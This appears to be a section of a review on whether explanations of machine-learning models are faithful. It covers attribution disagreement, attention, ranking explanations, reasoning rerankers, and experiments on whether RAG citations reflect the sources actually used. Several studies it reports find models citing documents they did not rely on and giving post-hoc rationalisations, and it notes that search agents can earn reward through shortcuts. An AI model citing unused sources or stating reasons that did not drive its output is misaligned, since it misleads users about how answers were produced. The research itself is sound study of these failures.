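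On the reoffending data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This pattern makes sense if the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each input and the second measures how much each input contributed. For the loan rule that rejects applicants with either problem, a gradient of zero and an Integrated Gradients score of one half are both correct. Disagreement therefore does not prove that either method is unfaithful, but it is a serious problem for anyone who has to act on one of two bar charts both labelled "importance".

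In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 people compared conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose a version of SHAP 66.7% of the time. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more often. It treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks on a model, which seems a reasonable defence of attribution, although two methods can agree and both be wrong.

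A single method can also give different results when developers retrain the model. The researchers behind *Signal or noise?* trained networks to classify heart traces, changing only the random numbers that set up the training. The networks all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The paper counts this against the methods, citing the principle that functionally equivalent models should get similar scores. According to *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, the designers of Integrated Gradients made a strict form of this principle an axiom: networks with the same output for every input must receive identical scores. But two networks can be equally accurate without having the same outputs everywhere, so the heart-trace maps may differ because the networks rely on different parts of the trace. (A method that obeys the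 axiom also cannot distinguish two procedures that compute the same function by different steps.)

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some of this instability is unavoidable. When features are collinear, meaning they carry overlapping information, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose that total debt and monthly repayments rise and fall together. One training run may put most of the weight on debt and the next on repayments, so a ranking that is faithful to each model will keep changing. They found that the two possible orders of such a pair are equally likely, and they checked their theorems by computer. Their remedy is to average SHAP scores over many trained models. The averaged ranking is more stable, but it describes all of those models together, while a rejected applicant wants to know about the one that rejected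 them.

### The dispute over attention

Attention is a component of many language-processing networks that assigns a weight to each position in a text. The weights add up to 1 and set how much each position contributes to a summary. They look like importance scores and need no extra computation, so many papers presented them as explanations.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention explains the predictions of recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. They reasoned that if it does, attention should agree with other measures of importance, and different attention should lead to different predictions. Neither was consistently true. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradient-based importance was 0.37. On telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

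Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". Other weights highlighted "was" instead, and the prediction was essentially the same. Randomly shuffling this review's weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. In some cases, notably hospital notes from patients with diabetes, changing the attention did change the prediction. They suspected that a few words in these notes reveal the diagnosis.

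Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, that a network learns its attention together with its other parts. Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a prediction may have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second does not refute the first.

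They first checked whether the networks needed attention at all. Fixing all the attention weights to be equal lowered the F1 score on one news task only from 0.964 to 0.960, where 1 is perfect. They remarked that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both news tasks.

Next they trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, such a model scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, although its attention differed considerably. The alternative attention patterns were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, but they confirmed that models can make similar predictions with quite different attention.

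Finally, they used attention weights from one model as fixed weights in a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On the diabetes notes, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned, 0.753 with weights from the original model and only 0.503 with weights from the copying model. On film reviews, the copying model's weights gave worse results than equal weights.

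Jain and Wallace's experiments show that an attention heat map does not by itself establish that the highlighted words caused the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter's last experiment shows that ordinary attention finds words that are useful for the task. That is closer to support than to faithfulness, since a word can be good evidence of diabetes without having influenced the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter say their results should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation from attention.

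*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the debate rested largely on models that classify text. Models that generate text have far more attention weights to interpret. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model in that paper, has 16 layers with 32 attention heads each, so it computes 512 sets of weights for every token.

### Language models and known answers

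A language model's answer depends on the text it has already written as well as on the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore traces influence from the prompt through the model's own earlier output. To test the resulting importance scores, it disturbs the prompt in order of importance and measures how quickly the output changes. On two sets of questions with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this method beat scoring each output token separately in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11%. On mathematics problems the average gain was 16%. These gains are relative, so the better method could still miss most of what produced an answer.

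Deletion tests are harder to interpret for language models than for classifiers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested whether a model could still write a given sentence from only the source sentences that an attribution method had selected, and whether it could do so without them. For every method, removing the selected sentences had a limited effect, because the model could write plausible text from memory. The comparison between methods also depended on the similarity measure. A version of LIME did well under cosine similarity, partly because the sentences it picked shared words with the output.

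*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for attribution scores. The scores should predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changed input should be similar to the model's training data. Gradients fail the first condition because people usually want to know about larger changes than a gradient describes. Methods that delete parts of the input fail the second unless the model was trained on text with gaps, which is one way to make a model interpretable by design. Tests of faithfulness use different proxies for a process that nobody observes directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the tests' conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

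Another test compares attribution scores with the effects of changes inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features of a language model's internal activity. The researchers steered the model by adding a chosen direction to that activity, and checked whether the scores had predicted the effects. With a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads information from the activity), SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores correlated at 0.256 with how much each feature mattered. Their correlation with the direction of its effect was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero. The probe's own weights did better on direction, at 0.410. Results for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were similar when a small neural network replaced the linear probe. The scores therefore gave a modest indication of which features mattered, but not of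 whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

Attribution does better on small problems with known answers. In *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings*, networks learned to judge whether a proposed solution satisfies a set of numerical constraints. In one example with five features and three constraints, the proposed solution broke the third constraint, with a total of 1.51 against a limit of 1.44. All four attribution methods in the study attributed the result mainly to the three features that contributed most to the violation. The plain gradient scores were sometimes tiny, for much the same reason that the gradient for debt is zero at 75%, but their relative sizes were still informative.

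Even when a test has a known answer, researchers have to decide whether the scores should describe the model or the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, LIME, gradients and Integrated Gradients for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity being predicted. Suppose one sensor records a patient's heartbeat plus background noise, and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second sensor alone carries no information about the patient, so a doctor who takes its high score as a sign of disease will be misled. But the model does use that sensor, so an explanation that left it out would misdescribe how the model reached its output.

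## Explaining a ranked list after it has been ordered

Most feature attributions explain a single number, such as a classifier's score for one applicant. A ranker outputs an order, which amounts to a set of pairwise comparisons. A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so a list of fifty documents contains 1,225, and each can have a different reason.

A pointwise explanation accounts for one item's score, a pairwise explanation for why one item ranks above another, and a listwise explanation for the order of the whole list or of a part such as the top ten.

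### Three documents

Suppose a search engine gives each document a score of 10 × match + freshness, where match measures how well the document fits the query. Document A has match 0.9 and freshness 0.2, B has 0.9 and 0.8, and C has 0.5 and 0.5. The engine returns B, then A, then C.

| | From match | From freshness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 9.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 |
| Score of B | 9.0 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
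| Score of C | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| B's lead over A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B's lead over C | 4.0 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| A's lead over C | 4.0 | −0.3 | 3.7 |

A and B fit the query equally well, and B ranks above A only because it is fresher. A pointwise explanation of B correctly attributes 9.0 of its 9.8 points to its match with the query, but someone who wants to know why B came first will probably conclude from this that B fits the query best.

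Changing the baseline helps only if the new baseline is A, the document B is being compared with. Measured from the average of the three documents, B gets 1.33 points from match and 0.3 from freshness, so match still looks like the main reason. Measured from A, B gets nothing from match and 0.6 points from freshness, which is the pairwise explanation.

B still needs its high match to stay first. If its match fell to 0.83, its score would be 9.1 and A would overtake it. So match helps explain how B could lose first place, but not what sets B apart from A.

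### Approximating the ranker

One way to explain a complex ranker is to find a simpler one that produces nearly the same order. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) describes two earlier methods that do this by adding terms to the query. For example, a ranker that only counts matching words might reproduce a neural search engine's results for "jaguar speed" once someone adds "cat" and "prey". The added words suggest that the engine treated the query as being about the animal. Both methods look for terms that preserve as many of the original pairwise preferences as possible. One combines several simple rankers, which helps when no single one can account for the whole order. But a ranker that used some unrelated feature could happen to produce the same order.

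RankingSHAP keeps the original ranker and measures how much each feature contributes to the order. To hide a feature, it gives every document in the list the same value for it, so the feature can no longer distinguish them. It then reranks the documents and compares the new order with the original using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both lists minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It estimates Shapley values for tau, as SHAP does for a classifier's score.

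In the example, hiding match leaves the order B, C, A. Two pairs agree with the original and one is reversed, so tau is 1/3. Hiding freshness leaves A and B tied above C, so tau is 2/3 if a tie counts as zero. Hiding both features ties all three items, so tau is 0. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for match and 1/3 for freshness.

Freshness now gets a third of the credit, compared with 8% in the pointwise explanation of B. This share still doesn't show that freshness decided first place, because it averages over all three comparisons. RankingSHAP allows other measures of change, such as the position of one document or the order of selected pairs. If the measure covers only the order of A and B, freshness gets all the credit.

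### How well the explanations work

Heuss and colleagues first tried their method on a hiring ranker they had written themselves. The ranker adds up skills, experience and grades, then multiplies the total by 0.7 for candidates from one disfavoured university. It also multiplies the total by 0.1 for candidates who do not meet the job requirements, unless they come from a favoured university.

When every candidate met the requirements, RankingSHAP correctly gave the requirements feature a score near zero, because it could not affect the order. Pointwise SHAP still treated it as important, since meeting the requirements raises each candidate's own score. When the list included a strong candidate from the disfavoured university, only RankingSHAP gave the university feature more importance than in an ordinary list. But the university feature's importance also rose when candidates came from countries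 with different grading scales, where the ranker had a good reason to use it. A high score can therefore point to a list worth investigating, but someone still has to find out why the feature mattered.

They then used two collections of real search data, MQ2008 with 46 features per document and MSLR-10k with 136. For each query they estimated the true importance of every feature from 65,536 samples. They then measured how many places, on average, each method's ranking of the three most important features was off:

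| Method | MQ2008 | MSLR-10k |
|---|---|---|
| RankingSHAP | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| RankLIME (a listwise version of LIME) | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| Pointwise SHAP, averaged over the top five documents | 2.7 | 24.1 |
| Random scores | 21.1 | 66.9 |

The comparison favours RankingSHAP because the "true" importance is a more careful estimate of the same quantity RankingSHAP is designed to estimate. The results show that RankingSHAP estimates this quantity well, but not that the quantity is the best explanation of a ranking. Heuss and colleagues also advise caution about these metrics, since the reference values are only approximate.

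In *Local Point-Wise Explanations of LambdaMART*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström compared five methods of explaining LambdaMART, a ranker that combines many decision trees, often hundreds. The methods were LIME, SHAP, two adaptations of LIME for rankers, and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces one feature at a time with other values from the data and averages the change in the document's score. They tested the methods on documents from more than 100 queries in each of three datasets and found that, across several measures, none was clearly best.

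One of their measures correlates the explanation with how often the model's trees use each feature on the path to a document's score. The best correlations on the three datasets were 0.57, 0.53 and 0.58, from SHAP on the first and LPI on the other two. Random scores had a correlation of about zero, so the explanations do contain information about the model, though a feature that the trees use often doesn't necessarily have a large effect.

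LPI also did best on all three datasets in a test that replaces the supposedly important features with average values, which is not very surprising, since LPI works in much the same way as the test. The adaptations for rankers did best on a measure of whether the importance scores predict the effect of changing many features together. Random scores did best on two datasets by a measure called Fidelity, but this probably reflects a problem with the measure, because the study defines Fidelity as a squared error and then treats larger values as better.

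All of these tests evaluate pointwise explanations, so a method that passed every one could still explain B's 9.8 points without explaining why B ranked above A.

### Language models that rerank and give reasons

Many search systems use a fast method to find a shortlist and a slower model, called a reranker, to order it. Some rerankers are language models that write out their reasoning before ranking. Several studies have tested whether this reasoning affects the order, mostly to see whether it is worth the extra computation.

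In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to reason about each document separately and then label it relevant ("true") or not ("false"). They used the probability of "true" as the document's score. They then replaced the reasoning with a sentence stating that the model had finished thinking.

NDCG@10 is a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten. On BRIGHT, a collection of difficult queries, removing the reasoning raised the NDCG@10 of a 7-billion-parameter model from 27.8 to 30.8 but lowered that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 15.6 to 11.6. The reasoning therefore affected the order, although it made the larger model's rankings worse.

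The larger model's scores suggest why. With reasoning, it gave almost every document a score close to 0 or 1, while without reasoning 21.4% of its scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9. If the model writes that thirty documents are relevant, small differences in probability therefore determine their order, and the written reasons need not mention them.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, trained a model to write its relevance label twice, once before its reasoning and once after. The two labels were identical, but their probabilities produced different rankings. On one set of web searches, ranking by the first label scored 72.7 and ranking by the second scored 68.2. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the reasoning in between. The test may not fully isolate the reasoning, because the model could copy the first label when it writes the second. A reader would see the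 same text whichever label the system used, even though the reasoning had no effect on the order if the system used the first.

Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *Re3Rank*, tested the content of the reasoning more directly. In their system one model writes reasoning about the question and the candidate documents. A second model scores each document by the attention it receives from the words of that reasoning. Keeping the second model fixed, they changed what it read and measured the average share of relevant documents that reached the top three:

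| Text given to the scorer | Relevant documents in the top three |
|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 76.70% |
| Original reasoning without the names and answers the question requires | 76.11% |
| A neutral sentence repeated to the same length | 74.50% |
| Reasoning about another question | 70.82% |

The content of the reasoning affects performance, but most of the performance remains when the reasoning contains nothing useful. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because the scorer has already read the question and the documents, and uses information from them when it processes the text that follows. The averages do not show how many lists changed, since two different orders can be equally good. Training rewards the system only for better rankings, so the reasoning is not guaranteed to be readable to people, let alone a good explanation for them.

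Some reasoning that looks like deliberation may add little. Rank-K, a reranker that compares all the documents together, proposes and revises orderings as it writes. In *Stop Overthinking*, Liu and Li (2026) found that on average 21% of these orderings came after the last new one, so they only repeated earlier proposals. Training Rank-K on shorter examples shortened its output by 34% to 37% with almost no loss of ranking quality.

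### Testing a stated reason

In these rerankers, the model writes its reasoning before the system fixes the order, except when the system ranks by a label that comes before the reasoning. The closest test of the reason a model gives for rejecting a candidate is Rastogi (2026), *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Language models read short profiles of several candidates, chose one as the answer to a question, and named a fact missing from a rival's profile. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again.

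For example, Llama-3.1-8B rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change its choice.

The overall results were less clear:

- **Three models with four candidates.** In 25 cases, the missing fact moved the choice to the rival and the irrelevant sentence did not. The opposite happened in 7 cases, out of about 380. This difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests.
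- **Three other models with four candidates.** The corresponding counts were 10 and 6, which is not a significant difference.
- **The original models with six candidates.** The counts were 32 and 15, which is not significant after correction.

The strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence, not the missing fact. With six candidates, the model was more likely to choose the named rival after Rastogi added such a sentence to it than to choose an unmentioned candidate after the same edit (36 cases against 9). The rival is often the model's second choice, so even a meaningless edit may be enough to move it into first place.

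About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Even when supplying a fact does change the choice, its absence may not have caused the original rejection, since the added sentence could introduce a new reason. Rastogi concludes that the cause of the original decision is still unknown. The experiment also involves choosing only one candidate, so it does not show whether a stated reason affects the order of a full list.

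In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether labels affect how language models justify their preference between two summaries. The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older method. The researchers swapped the labels without changing the summaries. They also measured how much the explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same. They report substantial rationalisation that followed the labels. If an explanation changes with the labels while the verdict stays the same, it is doubtful evidence of what decided the verdict.

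### "Recommended because"

A recommender may rank its items before a separate component writes an explanation such as "recommended because you watched these films", so the explanation cannot affect the ranking. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) warns that such explanations may not reflect the evidence behind the recommendation. The paper's own system uses written guidelines while making recommendations, so the guidelines could influence the ranking. No known published test, for this or any other recommender, changes the stated reason and checks whether the ranking changes.

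Training can make the problem worse. According to *FIRE* (2025), developers often train the component that writes explanations on user reviews, which confuses a customer's opinion of an item with the system's reason for recommending it. FIRE instead generates its text from SHAP scores, which connects the text to the recommender. But SHAP scores for a single item can fail to show why it ranked above the others, as they do for document B.

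A more direct approach is to change the user's history and run the recommender again. *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations* (2026) examines LXR, a method that looks for past choices whose removal would drop an item from the recommendations. The resulting explanation might be "if you had not watched these three films, we would not have recommended this one". This is true of the recommender because removing those films does change the recommendation, though removing others might have the same effect. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) uses language models to turn such changes into prose, which can introduce further errors.

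*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) tests generated explanations in two ways. The first compares them with the reasons customers gave for their own preferences. A match shows that the explanation suits the customer, but the recommender may have used something else. The second uses four cases in which the researchers already knew which places had driven the recommendation, and checks whether the explanation names at least one of them.

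## Experiments on citations attached to answers

Like a recommender's explanation, a citation in a language model's answer seems to identify something that shaped the output. Checking that the source supports the statement does not show that the model used the source to write it. Testing whether it did requires changing the documents, asking the question again and comparing the results.

Most systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation. A search program finds documents related to the question, and the system adds them to the model's prompt. The model can then take its answer from these documents or from what it learned in training.

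### How answers get their citations

Some systems, such as RARR and LaMDA, write the answer first and find sources afterwards, according to *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). Others retrieve documents, give them to the model to write an uncited answer, and then search again for sources to attach. In systems such as WebGPT and GopherCite, the model writes the answer and the citations together.

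Citations that a separate search adds to a finished answer are post hoc by construction. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations unfaithful by design, because the search retrieves the document too late for it to influence the answer. If the model already had documents in its context while writing, the later search may return one that it used, but the design does not ensure this. Citations that the model writes along with the answer could reflect what it used, but this is not guaranteed either.

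*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) surveys methods that draw on external evidence. Of the methods it covers, 58% retrieve the evidence before writing, 18% retrieve it afterwards, and most of the rest receive it as part of the task.

Adding citations afterwards works well by the usual measures. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared it with citing while writing, using the same 8-billion-parameter model for nearly all the methods. On one set of open questions, the most elaborate post-hoc method included 75% of the reference citations, against 37% for citing while writing. On a fact-checking task, citing while writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but included only 27% of the reference citations, against 74%. Human judges found every claim properly backed in 78% of post-hoc answers and 69% of answers cited during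 writing. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend post-hoc citation as the first choice for high-stakes uses, which is reasonable for people who mainly want to check statements. But none of the measures tests whether the cited sources helped produce the answer, so a system can score well on all of them even if the sources played no part.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation:

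- The document is among those the system retrieved as context.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The system retrieves one document stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. If it took the answer from that document, the citation is faithful. But nearly every language model has learned this fact in training, so the model may have recalled the answer and then picked a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The reader would see the same text, and the citation would still be correct, but it would not be faithful because the document did not affect the answer.

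They also derive two tests that a faithful citation should pass. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it in a different way, for example from another document or from memory. Second, if someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. Their experiment uses the second test.

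### Planting words in other documents

Wallat and colleagues studied Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it real search queries that Wikipedia can answer, each with five retrieved passages. The model predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote it again with citations.

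The researchers then took a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document. They put that document in the context and asked the question again. If the model now cited this document for the same phrase, they treated it as a sign of post-rationalisation, because the document contained the words but gave no reason to believe the claim.

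The new answer repeated the old phrase in 63–70% of cases. In those cases, the model cited the planted document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 55% when the original answer had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it.

The paper's headline result, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, comes from these relevant but uncited documents. The figure is the rate at which the model cited planted documents, not an estimate of how many of its ordinary citations are unfaithful. The test is also meant to use irrelevant documents, but the model had classified these as relevant. The random documents fit the test better, and the model cited them much less often. In some of the paper's examples, a phrase has several citations, so a planted document may sometimes have been cited alongside the original document rather than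 in place of it.

### A control without the planted words

A model might cite a planted document for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the missing control by running the same context without those words. They subtracted the citation rate in the control from the rate with the words planted, and called the difference the attributable rate.

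Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and required it to give exactly one citation per sentence. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited a passage about Ledger. They copied four words of this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon passage, although the passage about Ledger was still in the context.

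In their main test, they planted the four words in a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited. The control rate in this test is zero by construction, because removing the words restores the original context. The model always picks its most probable next token, so it then writes the original answer again, with the original citation.

In another variant, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and counted a citation to that passage anywhere in the new answer. Raw rates were between 79% and 90%, which looks like rampant post-rationalisation. But every original answer already cited the passage somewhere, so the control rate was 100%:

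| Question set | Uncited passage, words planted | Uncited passage, control | Already cited passage, words planted | Already cited passage, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 0% | 84.1% | 100% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 0% | 78.9% | 100% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 0% | 82.0% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 0% | 89.6% | 100% |

The high raw rates therefore came entirely from how Khan and Bhuyan selected the passages. When they counted only citations attached to the original claim, the attributable rates for these passages were between 10.6% and 19.7%, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. (Wallat and colleagues also looked for a citation of the same phrase, so the 100% control does not explain away their 55%.)

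In the control condition, passages taken from unrelated questions were cited at a rate of only 0.2% across all the models tested, so an unrelated passage is almost never cited just because it is in the context.

On the three question sets based on Wikipedia, about one in eleven to one in seven claims followed the planted words, far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found. Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, whether or not the new answer repeated the planted words, but this explains only part of the gap. Wallat and colleagues' rate would still have been above 35% even if none of the answers they left out had cited the planted document. The studies also used different models, prompts and citation formats. RAGTruth, which uses text from the wider web, gave a much lower rate than the Wikipedia sets under identical conditions, so no single rate describes a model in general.

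Khan and Bhuyan did not test four unrelated words in the same position. That control would show how many citations move because the words match the answer, and how many move because any extra text at the end of a passage can change a close decision.

### Training on correct answers

Developers train many search agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent when its answer matches a reference. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) points out that an agent can earn this reward by taking a shortcut that ignores part of the question, or by inventing something that happens to be right. The reward is also the same whichever source the agent cites.

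Khan and Bhuyan tested whether such training improves citations anyway. They chose three agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so all of them started from the same model. These are the attributable rates for relevant but uncited passages:

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
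| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model on any question set. R-Search had higher rates on all four, but only the 3-point rise on RAGTruth was significant.

The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. A fall of that size would halve a starting rate of 14%, and it is impossible on RAGTruth, where the starting rate is below 7%. The results rule out a very large improvement on the Wikipedia questions, but the experiment could have missed a smaller, useful one. For Search-R1 on NQ, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2.

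Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages and did not let the agents search. This kept the evidence constant but took the agents out of the setting they had trained for. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, and the questions it did answer may not be typical. The agents had also received extra training that the base model had not, so even a clear difference between them would not have isolated the effect of the reward.

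Rewarding a model for good citations does not necessarily make it base its answers on the sources it cites. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses a language model to judge how well the cited text supports each claim, giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A model can score 1 on a claim by answering from memory and then finding a source that agrees.

### Does a moved citation mean an unused source?

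Khan and Bhuyan conclude that the model in the Joker example cited a source it had not used. This may well be true of the cartoon passage, but the model may still have used the passage about Ledger, which it cited first.

Imagine two models that both choose citations by matching words. One reads the actor's name in the passage about Ledger, while the other recalls it from training:

| Change to the passages | Model that reads the name | Model that recalls the name |
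|---|---|---|
| None | "Heath Ledger", cites the Ledger passage | "Heath Ledger", cites the Ledger passage |
| Four words added to the cartoon passage | "Heath Ledger", cites the cartoon passage | "Heath Ledger", cites the cartoon passage |
| A different actor's name in the Ledger passage | Gives the new name | "Heath Ledger" |

Planting words moves the citation for both models, so the test shows how they choose citations but not where they get their answers. The original citation was faithful only for the model that reads the name. The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that recalls every answer but chooses sources by their meaning would pass, because the planted words would not change its citations.

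Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that even the new citation can be interpreted another way. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the cartoon passage contained the words of the answer. "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a text about the Joker is poor evidence, but a model that cites it may be following the instruction. They did not check by hand how often this interpretation fits.

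There is some evidence from inside a model that citing can be separate from answering. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda. They asked each question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an unrelated document. They then used activation patching, which copies parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, and measured whether this made the model more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

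An important part of citing seems to be noticing that a name in the question also appears in the document. Activity at the point where the model writes the answer was not among the strongest influences on citing. When van Dort and Heuss made the components that favour citing 20% stronger, over 90% of missing citations appeared, with a negligible effect on the accuracy of the answers.

This is consistent with a model that uses a document for its answer but decides whether to cite it by a cruder test. However, van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not show that the two processes are separate. The irrelevant documents in their experiment were also about other subjects, so matching names was a good way to tell which documents to cite.

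A page's layout, as well as its wording, can affect how often a model cites it. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) recorded web searches by an agent based on GPT-5.4 and found 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair in two versions with the same facts, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists, and had the model write its answer again from each version. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer on average than the prose version, while citations of the other page hardly changed. The results were inconclusive on whether layout affected the model's chance of citing the page at all.

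Selvam and Ghosh measured which page the model cited, not which page it relied on. If headings and lists make a page easier for the model to use, the extra citations could accurately reflect what it relied on. They also found that 15% of decisions about whether to cite a page changed when the model answered again from an identical record. In systems with this much randomness, a single changed citation is weak evidence.

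### Removing the source

Removing a source is a more direct test of whether it mattered. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, removed retrieved documents one at a time and had a 3-billion-parameter model answer again. In their worked example, which asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the citations passed a check against the reference sources. But one cited document had only a weak influence on the output, while seven uncited documents had a noticeable influence.

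This is a single example, because Faizan and Alharthi did not run the removals across their 7,405 test questions. Their influence score depends mostly on how many words of the answer change, so it counts mere rewording as influence. They also label a document influential if its score is above a minimum and at least the median for that question, so the method is set up to flag about half of the documents. The example shows that a correct citation list can omit documents that affect the wording, but it is weak evidence of how often the substance of an answer comes from uncited sources.

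An answer that stays the same after a passage is removed is also hard to interpret. Suppose two passages both give the date of a battle. Removing either one leaves the answer the same because the other still supplies the date. Removing both may also leave it the same if the model learned the date in training. Faizan and Alharthi add that a document can change a model's word probabilities without changing the words it writes.

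### Altering the source

Changing the content of the sources avoids some of these problems, because the model then has to choose between conflicting values. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false value everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. They attributed the claim to the passages if the model gave the false value, and to memory if it repeated the original. They set aside answers that gave neither.

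For example, when altered passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still answered that it began in 1037 and cited two of them. When the passages misdated the first iPhone, the same model took the wrong date from them and answered that it came out in 1967.

On a set of factual questions, the share of claims from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). For Llama-3.1-8B it was 15.7%. In the four models with 3 billion parameters or more, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a citation was almost no help in telling the two apart.

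Abbas and colleagues' first results were about twice as high because they had changed the text of the passages but not the titles. A model could read the right year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test would wrongly count the answer as coming from memory. After they corrected this, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The result also depends on how false the new date is:

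| Size of the change | Claims from memory, Qwen2.5-7B | Claims from memory, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting an absurd date may simply be good judgement. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and they think the smallest change comes closest to testing where the answer came from. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model's answer included both the false value and the memorised one, and noted that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages, and excluding them would raise that model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

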